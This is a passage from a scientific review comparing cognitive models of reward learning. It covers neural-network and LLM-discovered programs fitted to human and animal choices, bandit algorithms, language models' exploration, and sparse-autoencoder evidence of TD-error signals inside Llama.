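The number of units is a less dependable finding. For four rats on a two-stage task, a two-unit network did about as well as any. Kasenberg and colleagues also fitted networks to rats on a two-stage task, and their search selected a network with 128 units, but one trained for only 100 steps. A large network that has barely trained may use few of its units, so its size is weak evidence of how many variables the behaviour requires.

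### What people remember between choices

The largest human study in this group is by Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning*. They collected more than 600,000 choices from 862 people on a four-armed drifting bandit with rewards between 1 and 100 points. They started from the best of many Q-learning models, one that included forgetting and perseveration, and replaced its parts with neural networks one step at a time. At each step, they measured how well the model predicted the choices of 86 people whose data were not used in training.

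| Model | What can determine the chosen arm's new value | Choices predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Best Q-learning model | the reward and the arm's old value, in a linear equation | 60.6% |
| RL-ANN | the same two inputs, in any equation | 60.8% |
| Context-ANN | the reward and the old values of all four arms | 65.4% |
| Memory-ANN | the reward and a separate memory of past rewards | 68.3% |
| Unrestricted recurrent network | the whole history | 68.3% |

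The perseveration part became more flexible in the same way. Guessing would score 25%.

RL-ANN could have learned any curved or irregular update, but it learned a nearly linear one and predicted no better than Q-learning, within the margin of error. So changing the equation for a single value doesn't help much in this task. The improvement came from giving the update more information. The memory in Memory-ANN changes how the model converts the next reward into a value, but never affects the choice directly. Eckstein and colleagues take this as evidence against all models in which an arm's value serves as both the memory of past rewards and the basis for choice.

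The models also played the task without being given any human choices. For a given latest reward, people were more likely to stay with an arm if its previous reward had been lower, as if they expected the improvement to continue. Q-learning does the opposite, because a higher earlier reward raises the arm's running average. Context-ANN and Memory-ANN both reproduced the human pattern, but only Memory-ANN came close to people's long runs on one arm. These runs averaged 6.9 choices in people, 7.5 in Memory-ANN and 4.5 in RL-ANN. One component of Memory-ANN's memory also predicted people's response times, which were not used in training.

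However, Memory-ANN's reward network never receives the arm's old value, so it could not have learned to adjust that value step by step. Its good fit means that such adjustments aren't necessary for predicting these choices, but people might make them anyway. Eckstein and colleagues also fitted one model to all participants. A model with a rich memory can use the first few dozen trials to adapt its predictions to the individual, which a Q-learning model with fixed parameters can't do. Their further analyses indicate that this advantage doesn't explain the main results, though they accept that it may contribute.

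Kasenberg and colleagues' programs for the same four-armed task had access to the old values. When the researchers automatically deleted or simplified parts of the programs, they found that the latest reward could overwrite the chosen arm's value. The values of the other arms drifted towards an average of recent rewards. Before these changes, the learning rule had looked like an ordinary prediction-error update.

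This rule makes the unusual prediction that the latest reward should encourage a person to repeat the choice, but rewards from earlier trials should encourage switching. This is because the earlier rewards have raised the values of the other arms, while newer rewards have overwritten their effect on the chosen arm's value. Kasenberg and colleagues tested for this pattern with a regression and found it, with negative effects for rewards from two to ten trials back. Eckstein and colleagues had found much the same pattern in people's preference for rising rewards. In their model, it comes from a hidden memory, while in the programs it comes from changing values for the other arms.

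Two of the programs also predicted that a single different choice erases the habit built up by a long run. People's probability of returning to an arm after one switch rose with the length of the run up to about five choices and then fell, whereas in the handcrafted model it kept rising. The researchers then built a combined program by hand, and it reproduced the human pattern. They chose its forgetting rule partly for its performance on this statistic, which weakens the match as evidence. The pattern in people's choices doesn't depend on the program, but both checks reanalysed existing data, so a new experiment would be a stronger test.

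In Ji-An and colleagues' analysis of 918 people on a four-armed drifting bandit, rewards sometimes lowered the networks' values for unchosen arms, whereas in the programs rewards raise them. This apparent contradiction may be partly a difference in description, since softmax uses only differences between values. Raising the chosen arm's value by 10 and the others by 2 has the same effect on the next choice as raising the chosen one by 6 and lowering the others by 2. Only the effects on later choices can distinguish the two descriptions.

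### Programs for flies, monkeys and rats

In an earlier program search, Castro and colleagues found programs that outperformed the best existing cognitive models in all three species they studied. A thread about the work, *Can LLMs be used to discover interpretable models of human and animal behavior?* (2025), reports that choices simulated from these programs reproduced the important features of the real data.

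Kasenberg and colleagues extended the search to five datasets, and their programs matched neural networks on average, which the earlier programs had not done. On subjects not used in the search, the best-fitting programs for people raised the typical probability of the actual choice by 5.8 percentage points over the handcrafted model. The gains were about 0.5 points for rats, flies and monkeys on bandits, and 1.4 points for rats on a two-stage task. The programs' simulated choices also matched the effects of past rewards and choices in the real data more closely than the handcrafted models' simulated choices did.

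But the best-fitting programs were very hard to read. By a standard measure based on counts of operations and variables, they took about 13 times as much effort to understand as the handcrafted models. The second stage of the search simplified them while requiring them to keep 50%, 75% or 90% of the improvement in fit. The programs that kept 50% were on average simpler than the handcrafted models, and people could easily understand them. People often could not fully understand those that kept 90%. The required fit plays a similar role to λ in the DisRNN, since a stricter requirement reveals more mechanisms.

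The monkey programs suggest perhaps the clearest new hypothesis, which is that monkeys store novelty separately from expected reward. The monkeys chose among three images, and a new image occasionally replaced an old one. The usual model gives a new image a high starting value to represent novelty's appeal. Learning then reduces this bonus at the same rate as it updates the expected reward, and the model underestimates how strongly monkeys prefer new images at first. Eight of the nine simplified programs stored novelty in a separate variable that fades at its own rate. If the hypothesis is right, some neural activity should track novelty separately from expected reward.

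The programs for fruit flies adjusted the learning rate according to recent choices and rewards. Each fly had only one session, so the researchers fitted the parameters to many flies together. Some of the apparent adjustment could therefore reflect differences between flies, much as Memory-ANN's memory could reflect differences between people.

The outcome of a program search can also depend on its starting point. Kwon, Seo and Lee (2026), in *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models*, searched for models of 386 people on a three-armed reversal task, repeating each search five times. The standard model, with separate learning rates for good and bad surprises, had a BIC of 76.1 on held-out people (lower is better). Searches that started from this model averaged 74.5, ranging from 70.3 to 76.7. Searches that started without it reached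 70.6 almost every time, so starting from the standard model seems to have hindered the search.

Kwon and colleagues also warn that a program can score well by invalid means, such as using outcomes from later in the session. Their system automatically rejects such programs. When they turned this filter off, the fitted parameters were less consistently related to separate measures of people's cognition.

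### A curved equation for human learning

LaFollette and colleagues also applied SINDy to estimates reported by people. On each of 100 trials, participants saw whether a factory had produced a working phone and then stated the probability that the next one would work. From the reports of 455 people, SINDy found this equation:

change in Q = 0.11 × r − 0.24 × Q²

It accounted for 20% of the variation in the changes, compared with 14% for the Rescorla–Wagner rule. A second study, with 177 people, gave the same form with slightly different numbers and a smaller advantage (20% against 17%).

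Average estimates settle at the true probability under the Rescorla–Wagner rule, but under the new equation they settle where its two terms balance. With the first study's numbers, a person who sees only working phones ends up estimating the chance that a phone works at √(0.11/0.24), or 68%. The estimate settles at about 64% if 90% of phones work, and at about 21% if 10% do. The equation therefore predicts that people will underestimate high probabilities and overestimate low ones.

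The reports were consistent with this. When people's estimates were above the balance point, they lowered them on average even after seeing a working phone, which never happens under the Rescorla–Wagner rule. Noise in the reports may explain part of the drop, because someone who reports too high a number by accident will probably report a lower one next time, whatever their learning rule. The squared term is also only a rough average. When LaFollette and colleagues let the exponent vary between people, its mean was about 1.5 in the first study and 1.4 in the second, with wide variation.

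A better test used nine published datasets, including bandit data, that recorded choices but no reported estimates. LaFollette and colleagues replaced the Rescorla–Wagner rule in the original models with the quadratic rule. The BIC improved in eight of the nine datasets, by between 3 and about 1,000 points. The original analysis of one dataset had found that people planned ahead equally often for high and low stakes, but refitting the same choices with the quadratic rule indicated less planning when the stakes were high.

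This is hard to reconcile with Eckstein and colleagues' finding that a free choice of equation made almost no difference, because RL-ANN could have learned a quadratic update. The difference may come from the tasks, since most of LaFollette and colleagues' evidence concerns outcomes that either happen or don't, while the four-armed bandit awarded up to 100 points. Alternatively, the quadratic rule may fit better because its two separate weights capture some other influence, such as forgetting, that the original models lack.

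### Extra variables or changing strategies

All these models use the same learning rule throughout a session. That assumption would be wrong for a rat that explores at first, then settles down and finally loses interest, and a method that fits a single rule might represent these changes as extra latent variables.

*Dynamic reinforcement learning reveals time-dependent shifts in strategy during reward learning* (Venditto, Miller and colleagues, 2024) modelled such changes directly in 20 rats performing a two-stage task. The model contains several simple strategies, such as planning from knowledge of where each choice usually leads or repeating the last choice. A hidden state, which can change on any trial, sets the weight of each strategy. In a simulated example, an agent relied on different strategies in different states. Fitting a model with fixed weights to its choices wrongly suggested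 an even mixture of strategies and gave incorrect learning rates.

Models with two, three and four states raised the typical probability of the rats' held-out choices by 0.77, 1.15 and 1.37 percentage points respectively, compared with a model with fixed weights. Venditto and colleagues used three states because the fourth varied from rat to rat. Rats usually began by exploring outcome ports they had not visited recently, then planned strongly towards reward, and later planned less and repeated their choices more.

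Choices alone can't fully distinguish an animal that switches between states from one with extra memory. Suppose a rat picks the better port 90% of the time when it is engaged and 50% when it isn't, and an observer thinks the two states are equally likely. The observer then predicts a 70% chance that the rat will pick the better port. If the rat picks the worse port, the probability that it was engaged falls to 17%, and the predicted chance of it picking the better port on the next trial, assuming the state lasts, falls to 57%. A network that predicts the rat's choices well must therefore keep a record of the mistake, even though the mistake changed nothing in the rat.

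A second agent could store this probability as a latent variable and randomise its choices accordingly, with no hidden state. The two agents would be observationally equivalent. The DisRNN's very slow latent, which depends on reward and changes how the rat learns, could therefore be either a memory used for learning or an indirect record of something like thirst, since a rat that has earned many rewards has also drunk a lot of water.

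Other models also hint that exploration declines over time. Two of Kasenberg and colleagues' programs for rats on a two-stage task made the first choices of a session more random, which fits an early exploring phase. Memory-ANN assigned a higher value to the same reward later in a block, which would make a person explore less.

Response times provide evidence that choices do not. Venditto and colleagues measured how long each rat waited before starting the next trial. Rats started sooner in the planning state than in the late, less engaged one. The passage of time explained 12% of the variation in waiting times, and the inferred state explained a further 2%. This effect is small, but the model had learned its states from choices alone.

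### What neurons can add

In four other rats, Venditto and colleagues compared the inferred states with recordings from the orbitofrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. Previous work on these recordings had shown that, between trials, many neurons reflect how much reward the rat expected from the port it had just visited. The planning strategy in the choice model uses the same quantity to learn.

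The researchers fitted the model to the rats' choices to estimate an expected value and a probable state for every trial. For each state, they then used a regression to predict each neuron's spike count from the expected value, the reward, the choice and several other variables. Expected value explained the most neural activity in the state with the strongest planning. Reward explained the most in the first state, when the rats were probably thirstiest. The state still explained some additional activity in a further regression that allowed for gradual changes over the session.

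These recordings make it less likely that the states are just a convenient summary of choices. They don't show that the rat's brain jumps between discrete strategies, because a gradual change in thirst could affect both the choices and the neurons. The value signal also doesn't distinguish the planning rule used in the analysis from other learning rules whose values rise and fall at about the same times, because those rules would predict similar activity.

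Interventions can distinguish between explanations that fit recorded data equally well. Miller and colleagues suggest setting one latent in a fitted DisRNN to zero on selected trials, simulating the resulting choices, and comparing them with an animal's choices when an experimenter silences neurons on the same trials. The rat with three latents would be a good candidate. If its slow variable adds directly to choice, as in the handcrafted model, silencing the neurons that carry it should shift the rat's choices immediately. If the variable changes how the other two learn, as in the network, the main effect should appear on later trials, in how strongly the rat responds to the rewards it received during the silencing. Researchers would first have to find neurons that carry the slow variable.

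## Checking behavioural inferences against the insides of artificial agents

Researchers can check a conclusion drawn from an artificial agent's choices alone by reading the agent's code, or by recording and changing any number in its memory. They don't have to find the right neurons first, as they would with an animal.

### Perseveration in algorithms that have none

*Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* provides a simple case. Its researchers took a model of human choice and fitted it to people, language models and three standard bandit algorithms. The model gives each arm a score and applies a softmax with inverse temperature β to the scores:

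score = Q + φ × S + ρ × (1 for the last arm chosen, 0 for the others)

Q is the arm's estimated value and S is the uncertainty about that value. A positive φ means the agent seeks out uncertain arms, and a positive ρ means it perseverates.

None of the three algorithms has a term for its last choice. The ε-greedy algorithm picks the arm with the highest average reward so far, except that with probability ε it picks an arm at random. UCB (upper confidence bound) adds a bonus to each arm's average, which is larger for arms it has tried less often, and picks the highest total. Thompson sampling draws a plausible mean for each arm from its current beliefs and picks the highest draw. The fits gave these values, with standard deviations in brackets. ρ is in reward points, while φ is a plain multiplier of the uncertainty:

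| Agent | ρ, two fixed arms | ρ, four drifting arms | φ, two fixed arms | φ, four drifting arms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.1 (0.3) | 5.5 (0.3) | 1.1 (0.1) | 0.9 (0.2) |
| UCB | 0.6 (0.2) | −2.5 (1.8) | 1.4 (0.3) | −10.0 (1.1) |
| Thompson sampling | 0.8 (0.5) | −4.8 (1.7) | −1.8 (0.6) | −13.2 (1.0) |
| ε-greedy | 0.9 (0.7) | 6.0 (0.7) or 15.9 (1.9) | −5.6 (1.0) | −0.8 (0.1) or −7.8 (0.6) |

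The paper gives two different sets of figures for ε-greedy with four arms. It concludes that all three algorithms perseverate, but its estimates only partly support this. With two arms, all three values of ρ are positive, though only UCB's is more than two standard deviations from zero. With four arms, the values for UCB and Thompson sampling are negative.

The clearest case comes from longer two-armed games of 300 rounds. An ε-greedy agent with ε = 0, which always picks the arm with the higher average, had a ρ of 12.5, the highest of all the settings tested. The researchers explain that such an agent repeats the same choice until new rewards change which arm has the higher estimate.

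That alone wouldn't require a perseveration term, because Q-learning also repeats choices when one arm is better. The term helps because softmax predictions depend on how far apart the arms' averages are, while this agent's choice probabilities depend only on which average is higher. Suppose ε is 0.1 and the fitted β is 0.15. If one arm's average is 20 points higher, softmax correctly predicts that the agent will choose it 95% of the time. If the average is only 1 point higher, softmax predicts 54%, but the agent still chooses it 95% of the time. The arm that is slightly ahead is usually also the one the agent chose last, so a bonus for repetition improves the prediction.

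A researcher with access to an algorithm's code can test whether its last choice affects its next one separately from what it has learned. The researcher can keep the stored averages and counts as they are, change only the record of which arm the algorithm chose last, and see that its next choice has the same probabilities as before. No experiment on a person can do this, because making the person choose a different arm also changes what they learn.

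The researchers accept that none of the algorithms belongs to the family of models they fitted. They treat the fit as a projection, which finds the readable parameters that come closest to reproducing an agent's choices without assuming that the agent works that way. They support this by showing that β falls from 0.70 to 0.01 as ε rises from 0 to 0.9, as expected if β measures randomness. But the other parameters also changed, even though only ε had changed in the code. ρ fell from 12.5 to 1.5, while φ went from 3.3 to −4.5 and then up to 27, although φ has little effect on choice when β is so small. A projected parameter can therefore be a fair summary of behaviour, but its name doesn't reliably identify which part of the agent produced that behaviour.

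### What the same fits say about language models

The language models in the study came from the ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek families of 2024 and early 2025, so newer models may behave differently. On the two-armed task, the basic models chose more randomly than people (β was between 0.21 and 0.27, compared with 0.44 for people) and showed no attraction to uncertain arms (φ was about zero). Asking them to think out loud raised φ to 1.7 for Gemini and 2.6 for DeepSeek, above the human value of 1.1, but only to 0.1 for ChatGPT. Models with built-in reasoning also explored uncertain arms more when they reasoned for longer.

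On the four-armed task, people still had a positive φ, but every language model's φ was negative, between −2.5 and −10.5. The researchers conclude that the models fail to direct their exploration effectively when rewards drift. This is a reasonable description of the models' behaviour, but a negative φ is weak evidence about the mechanism, because UCB had a fitted φ of −10 even though its code contains an explicit bonus for uncertainty.

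This is probably because UCB and the fitted model differ on which arms are uncertain. UCB treats the arms as fixed, so its uncertainty about an arm stays low once it has tried that arm many times. The fitted model assumes that the agent knows how fast the arms drift, so its uncertainty about an arm grows while the agent neglects it. When UCB ignores an arm it has already tried many times, the fitted model's uncertainty about that arm is high, and the fit therefore shows an aversion to uncertainty. The language models may also have treated the arms as fixed. Their tendency to choose the arm with the best average peaked around round 50, as UCB's did, and the researchers suggest that both had committed too early, as if the rewards were fixed.

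Similar performance didn't imply similar parameters either. Over 300 rounds, people lost an average of 1,509 points compared with always choosing the best arm, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 lost 1,532. But φ was 0.9 and ρ was 5.5 for people, while φ was −2.5 and ρ was −2.0 for DeepSeek-R1.

### Planning or inference in a trained network

A network trained by meta-reinforcement learning lacks the named variables found in an algorithm's code. Researchers train the network on many sessions of a task, adjusting its connection weights so that it earns more reward, and then freeze the weights. Its activity still carries information from trial to trial, so it learns within each new session, using a rule that training produced and no researcher wrote.

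Earlier researchers trained such a network on the two-stage task and tried to identify its rule. In this task, action A1 usually leads to state S1 and A2 to S2. One state gives more reward than the other, and which one does so sometimes changes. The standard summary statistic is the stay probability, or how often the agent repeats its first action after each kind of trial. An agent that reinforces its last action will tend to repeat A1 after any reward. The network instead tended to switch to A2 when A1 had led to S2, the less likely state, and then to a reward. The researchers interpreted this, together with the pattern of the network's prediction errors, as model-based planning, in which an agent learns the value of each state and works out which action is likely to lead to the better one.

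Ji-An and colleagues trained a network on the task and plotted how its preference changed after each kind of trial. The changes looked more like those of a Bayesian observer that infers which state is currently better.

The stay probability can't easily separate these two accounts because both agents respond to a reward in S2 by favouring A2, whichever action led there. They differ in how much their preferences move. Suppose the better state pays off 80% of the time and the other 20%, and ignore the chance of a swap. The table shows how far a reward in S2 lowers a Bayesian observer's belief that S1 is better, and how far it lowers the estimate of a simple planner that tracks the same quantity with a constant learning rate of 0.3:

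| Confidence in S1 before the reward | Drop, Bayesian observer | Drop, constant learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| 0.98 | 0.06 | 0.29 |

The planner changes most after its largest prediction errors, whereas the observer changes little when its belief is already near certainty. Stay probabilities average over these starting points, which hides the difference. The earlier interpretation was still partly right, since a Bayesian observer also needs a model of which action usually leads to which state.

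The network didn't match Bayesian inference exactly. An ideal observer with a given preference always changes that preference by the same amount after a given outcome. The network's changes varied, appearing in the plots as parallel lines, so its preference didn't fully summarise its state. Ji-An and colleagues attribute this to a trace of earlier inputs that distorts the inference. Such small differences would be hard to detect in an animal, because each trial reveals only one choice, but the network's output gives the exact probability of each action.

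### Comparing internal states with an ideal learner's

A more direct test compares the network's internal states with those of an ideal learner. This approach goes back to *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020), which studied trained networks on prediction and bandit tasks. The networks behaved much like the Bayes-optimal agents, so the paper also compared their computations and found that one system could approximately simulate the other. The bisimulation test in ATLAS applies the same idea to a fitted model and its generator.

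It may be possible to work out an ideal learner's state from a network's state but not the reverse, even if the two agents always make the same choices. In a two-armed bandit with fixed reward probabilities, an ideal learner needs only four counts, the wins and losses on each arm. A network might also remember the order of those wins and losses, which can't be worked out from the counts.

*Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (2025) notes that the internal states of meta-RL networks differed from the minimal Bayes-optimal ones even though the networks' choices had converged on the optimal policy. The paper adds modules that learn to predict the network's next observation, and in a two-armed bandit this brought the internal states closer to the ideal learner's. The training method can therefore change what a network stores without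 much change in how well it plays, so near-optimal choices are weak evidence that an agent holds a compact set of beliefs.

### Prediction errors inside a language model

In both of these cases, researchers had trained the network to earn reward. Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, looked for a reinforcement-learning signal in Llama 3 70B, which had learned to predict text. The signal was the temporal-difference (TD) error, the multi-step version of Q-learning's prediction error:

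TD error = reward + γ × (value of the best next action) − (value of the action taken)

The discount γ sets how much future reward counts. A standard bandit has no next step, so the middle term is zero and the prediction error is the usual r − Q.

In the first task, Llama chose left or right to enter one of two states, then chose again for a reward. The first choice earned no reward, and the same moves always led to the same result. Over 100 runs of 30 episodes each, Llama often learned the best path. Q-learning fitted its choices with a total negative log-likelihood of 2,729 (lower is better), against 2,864 for a version based only on immediate reward. A model that repeated past actions did worse than chance, at 5,745.

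Llama's behaviour could mean that it took later rewards into account when it made its first move, or that it copied the moves from the most rewarding earlier episode. An agent could do well by copying because the task had no randomness and the prompt contained the record of earlier episodes. Such an agent would look far-sighted without computing a TD error, but none of the three candidates worked this way.

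Demircan and colleagues therefore examined Llama's internal activity. Each of its 80 processing blocks represents a piece of text as 8,192 numbers, and a single number rarely has a clear meaning. For each block, they trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild the block's activity from a limited number of active features. One feature in block 34 had a correlation of 0.58 with the TD error of the fitted Q-learner. The feature's activity also jumped when the researchers changed the rewards or the routes partway through a run.

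They then set this feature to zero before each choice, which made Llama earn significantly less and behave less like a Q-learner. Removing the block's least correlated feature did not make Llama's choices less like a Q-learner's. Forcing the TD feature to a strongly negative value also made later activity match both Q-values and TD errors less closely.

Two further tasks gave similar results. In one, Llama read the record of a Q-learning agent moving through a grid and predicted its next move. It predicted better with the true rewards than with random ones, so it was using the rewards as well as the sequence of moves. Removing four TD-like features made its predictions much worse, while removing four control features had little effect. In the other task, which had no rewards, Llama saw a random walk through a network of named points and predicted the next point. Its activity correlated more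 strongly with a TD-style learner that predicts future visits (maximum correlation 0.62) than with a learner that counts transitions (0.49). Removing one TD-like feature cut Llama's accuracy from 24.3% to 18.9%.

The interventions are much stronger evidence than the behavioural fit, since they show that something resembling a TD error contributes to Llama's choices. But they do not show that Llama runs Q-learning. A correlation of 0.58 leaves two-thirds of the variation unexplained, and the researchers picked the best match from many features. The control was also fairly weak, because the feature least related to TD errors may have little to do with the task. A feature that tracks reward itself would have been a stronger one.

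A more specific test would raise the TD feature after a single choice and check whether Llama favours that choice when the same situation returns. It should do so if the feature updates a stored value. Demircan and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know which circuits compute the signal or use it to update values, and that the match with Q-learning is imperfect. They suggest adding a preference for repetition to the Q-learning model, since language models tend to repeat themselves. But the bandit algorithms show that a better fit wouldn't by itself establish that Llama has a separate mechanism for repetition.

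### Recovering programs from play

*RevengeBench* (Rahmani, Dziadzio and colleagues, 2026) gives language models the role of the experimenter. The hidden agents are 75 programs, each playing one of five games, including poker and a snake game. In each of five rounds, the model watches a program play 20 opponents and can write up to five opponents of its own to provoke informative behaviour. It must submit a working program that plays like the hidden one.

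The score compares the two programs' actions in the same situations, using new games the target played. Twelve language models closed 34% to 72% of the gap between a simple starter program and the target. These figures are somewhat high because they use each model's best round. For 16% to 55% of targets, depending on the model, the final program was worse than an earlier one.

Designing opponents improved recovery in 16 of the 20 combinations of four of the models and the five games, but the average gain was only 0.013 on a scale where 1 means completely different actions. DeepSeek v4 Pro gained 0.052, while two weaker models gained almost nothing on average. One of these two often submitted opponents that stood still.

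GPT-5, one of the learners, described a more targeted test in its notes on the snake game. It hypothesised that its target avoided unsafe moves, headed for the nearest food and broke ties by moving vertically. To test the tie-breaking rule, it looked for a position in which a vertical and a horizontal move would bring the snake equally close to food. Even a perfect result would have left the code undetermined, because different programs can break such ties in the same way. One might have an explicit rule favouring vertical moves, while another might check up, down, left and right in that order and keep the first of the best moves.

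Rahmani and colleagues note that distinct programs may behave almost identically over a limited number of games. They didn't measure how often this happened, because their score compares actions, not code. With the source code of every target available, a later study could check how often a learner that matches a target's actions has also found its procedure.

An imperfect copy can still be useful. Language models wrote opponents that beat the target more often when given the recovered program than when given the rules alone, though less often than when given the true source code. This test used targets that the learners had recovered especially well. The targets in *RevengeBench* are also simpler than a bandit learner in that they are fixed policies that don't adapt to their opponents from one game to the next.

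### What access to the internals leaves open

When the agent is a short program, researchers can answer most of the questions that its choices leave open by reading the code. The code shows whether the agent stores two values or one preference, and whether it has a term for repeating earlier choices. Researchers can also restart the program from any state and measure its choice probabilities after histories it would almost never produce on its own.

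A trained network is different because its variables aren't labelled. If a researcher can read each Q-value from a weighted sum of the units' activity, other weighted sums will give the sum and the difference (left minus right) of the Q-values just as accurately. Changing the activity doesn't necessarily help, because raising the left value by 0.1 is the same change as raising both the sum and the difference by 0.1. Researchers may therefore be unable to choose between these equivalent descriptions even when they can see every unit.

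*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* identifies underspecification as one of two sources of such ambiguity. It affects methods that look for information in a network's activity, because many explanations can predict the same recordings. The paper cites work in which sparse autoencoders found apparently meaningful features even in language models with random weights. Looking for TD-like features in a randomised copy of Llama would show how much of the correlation comes from the rewards and choices in the prompt. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) likewise urge care in drawing conclusions from the presence of information in a network, in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks. They list identifiability among the concerns about sparse autoencoders, along with features that change when the same training starts from a different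 random seed.

Overdetermination, in which several mechanisms are each enough to produce the behaviour, is a bigger problem for interventions. If a network holds two copies of a Q-value and either can guide its choices, silencing one doesn't change its behaviour, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the network doesn't use that copy. One result from Llama in the random-walk task may be a sign of such redundancy. After Demircan and colleagues removed the TD-like feature in block 64, the correlation with TD errors quickly recovered in later blocks, even though Llama's predictions stayed worse.

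Researchers can reduce underspecification by restricting the kinds of explanation they accept, though this may exclude the right one. To address overdetermination, they need more varied interventions, such as silencing both copies of a value together as well as each one alone.
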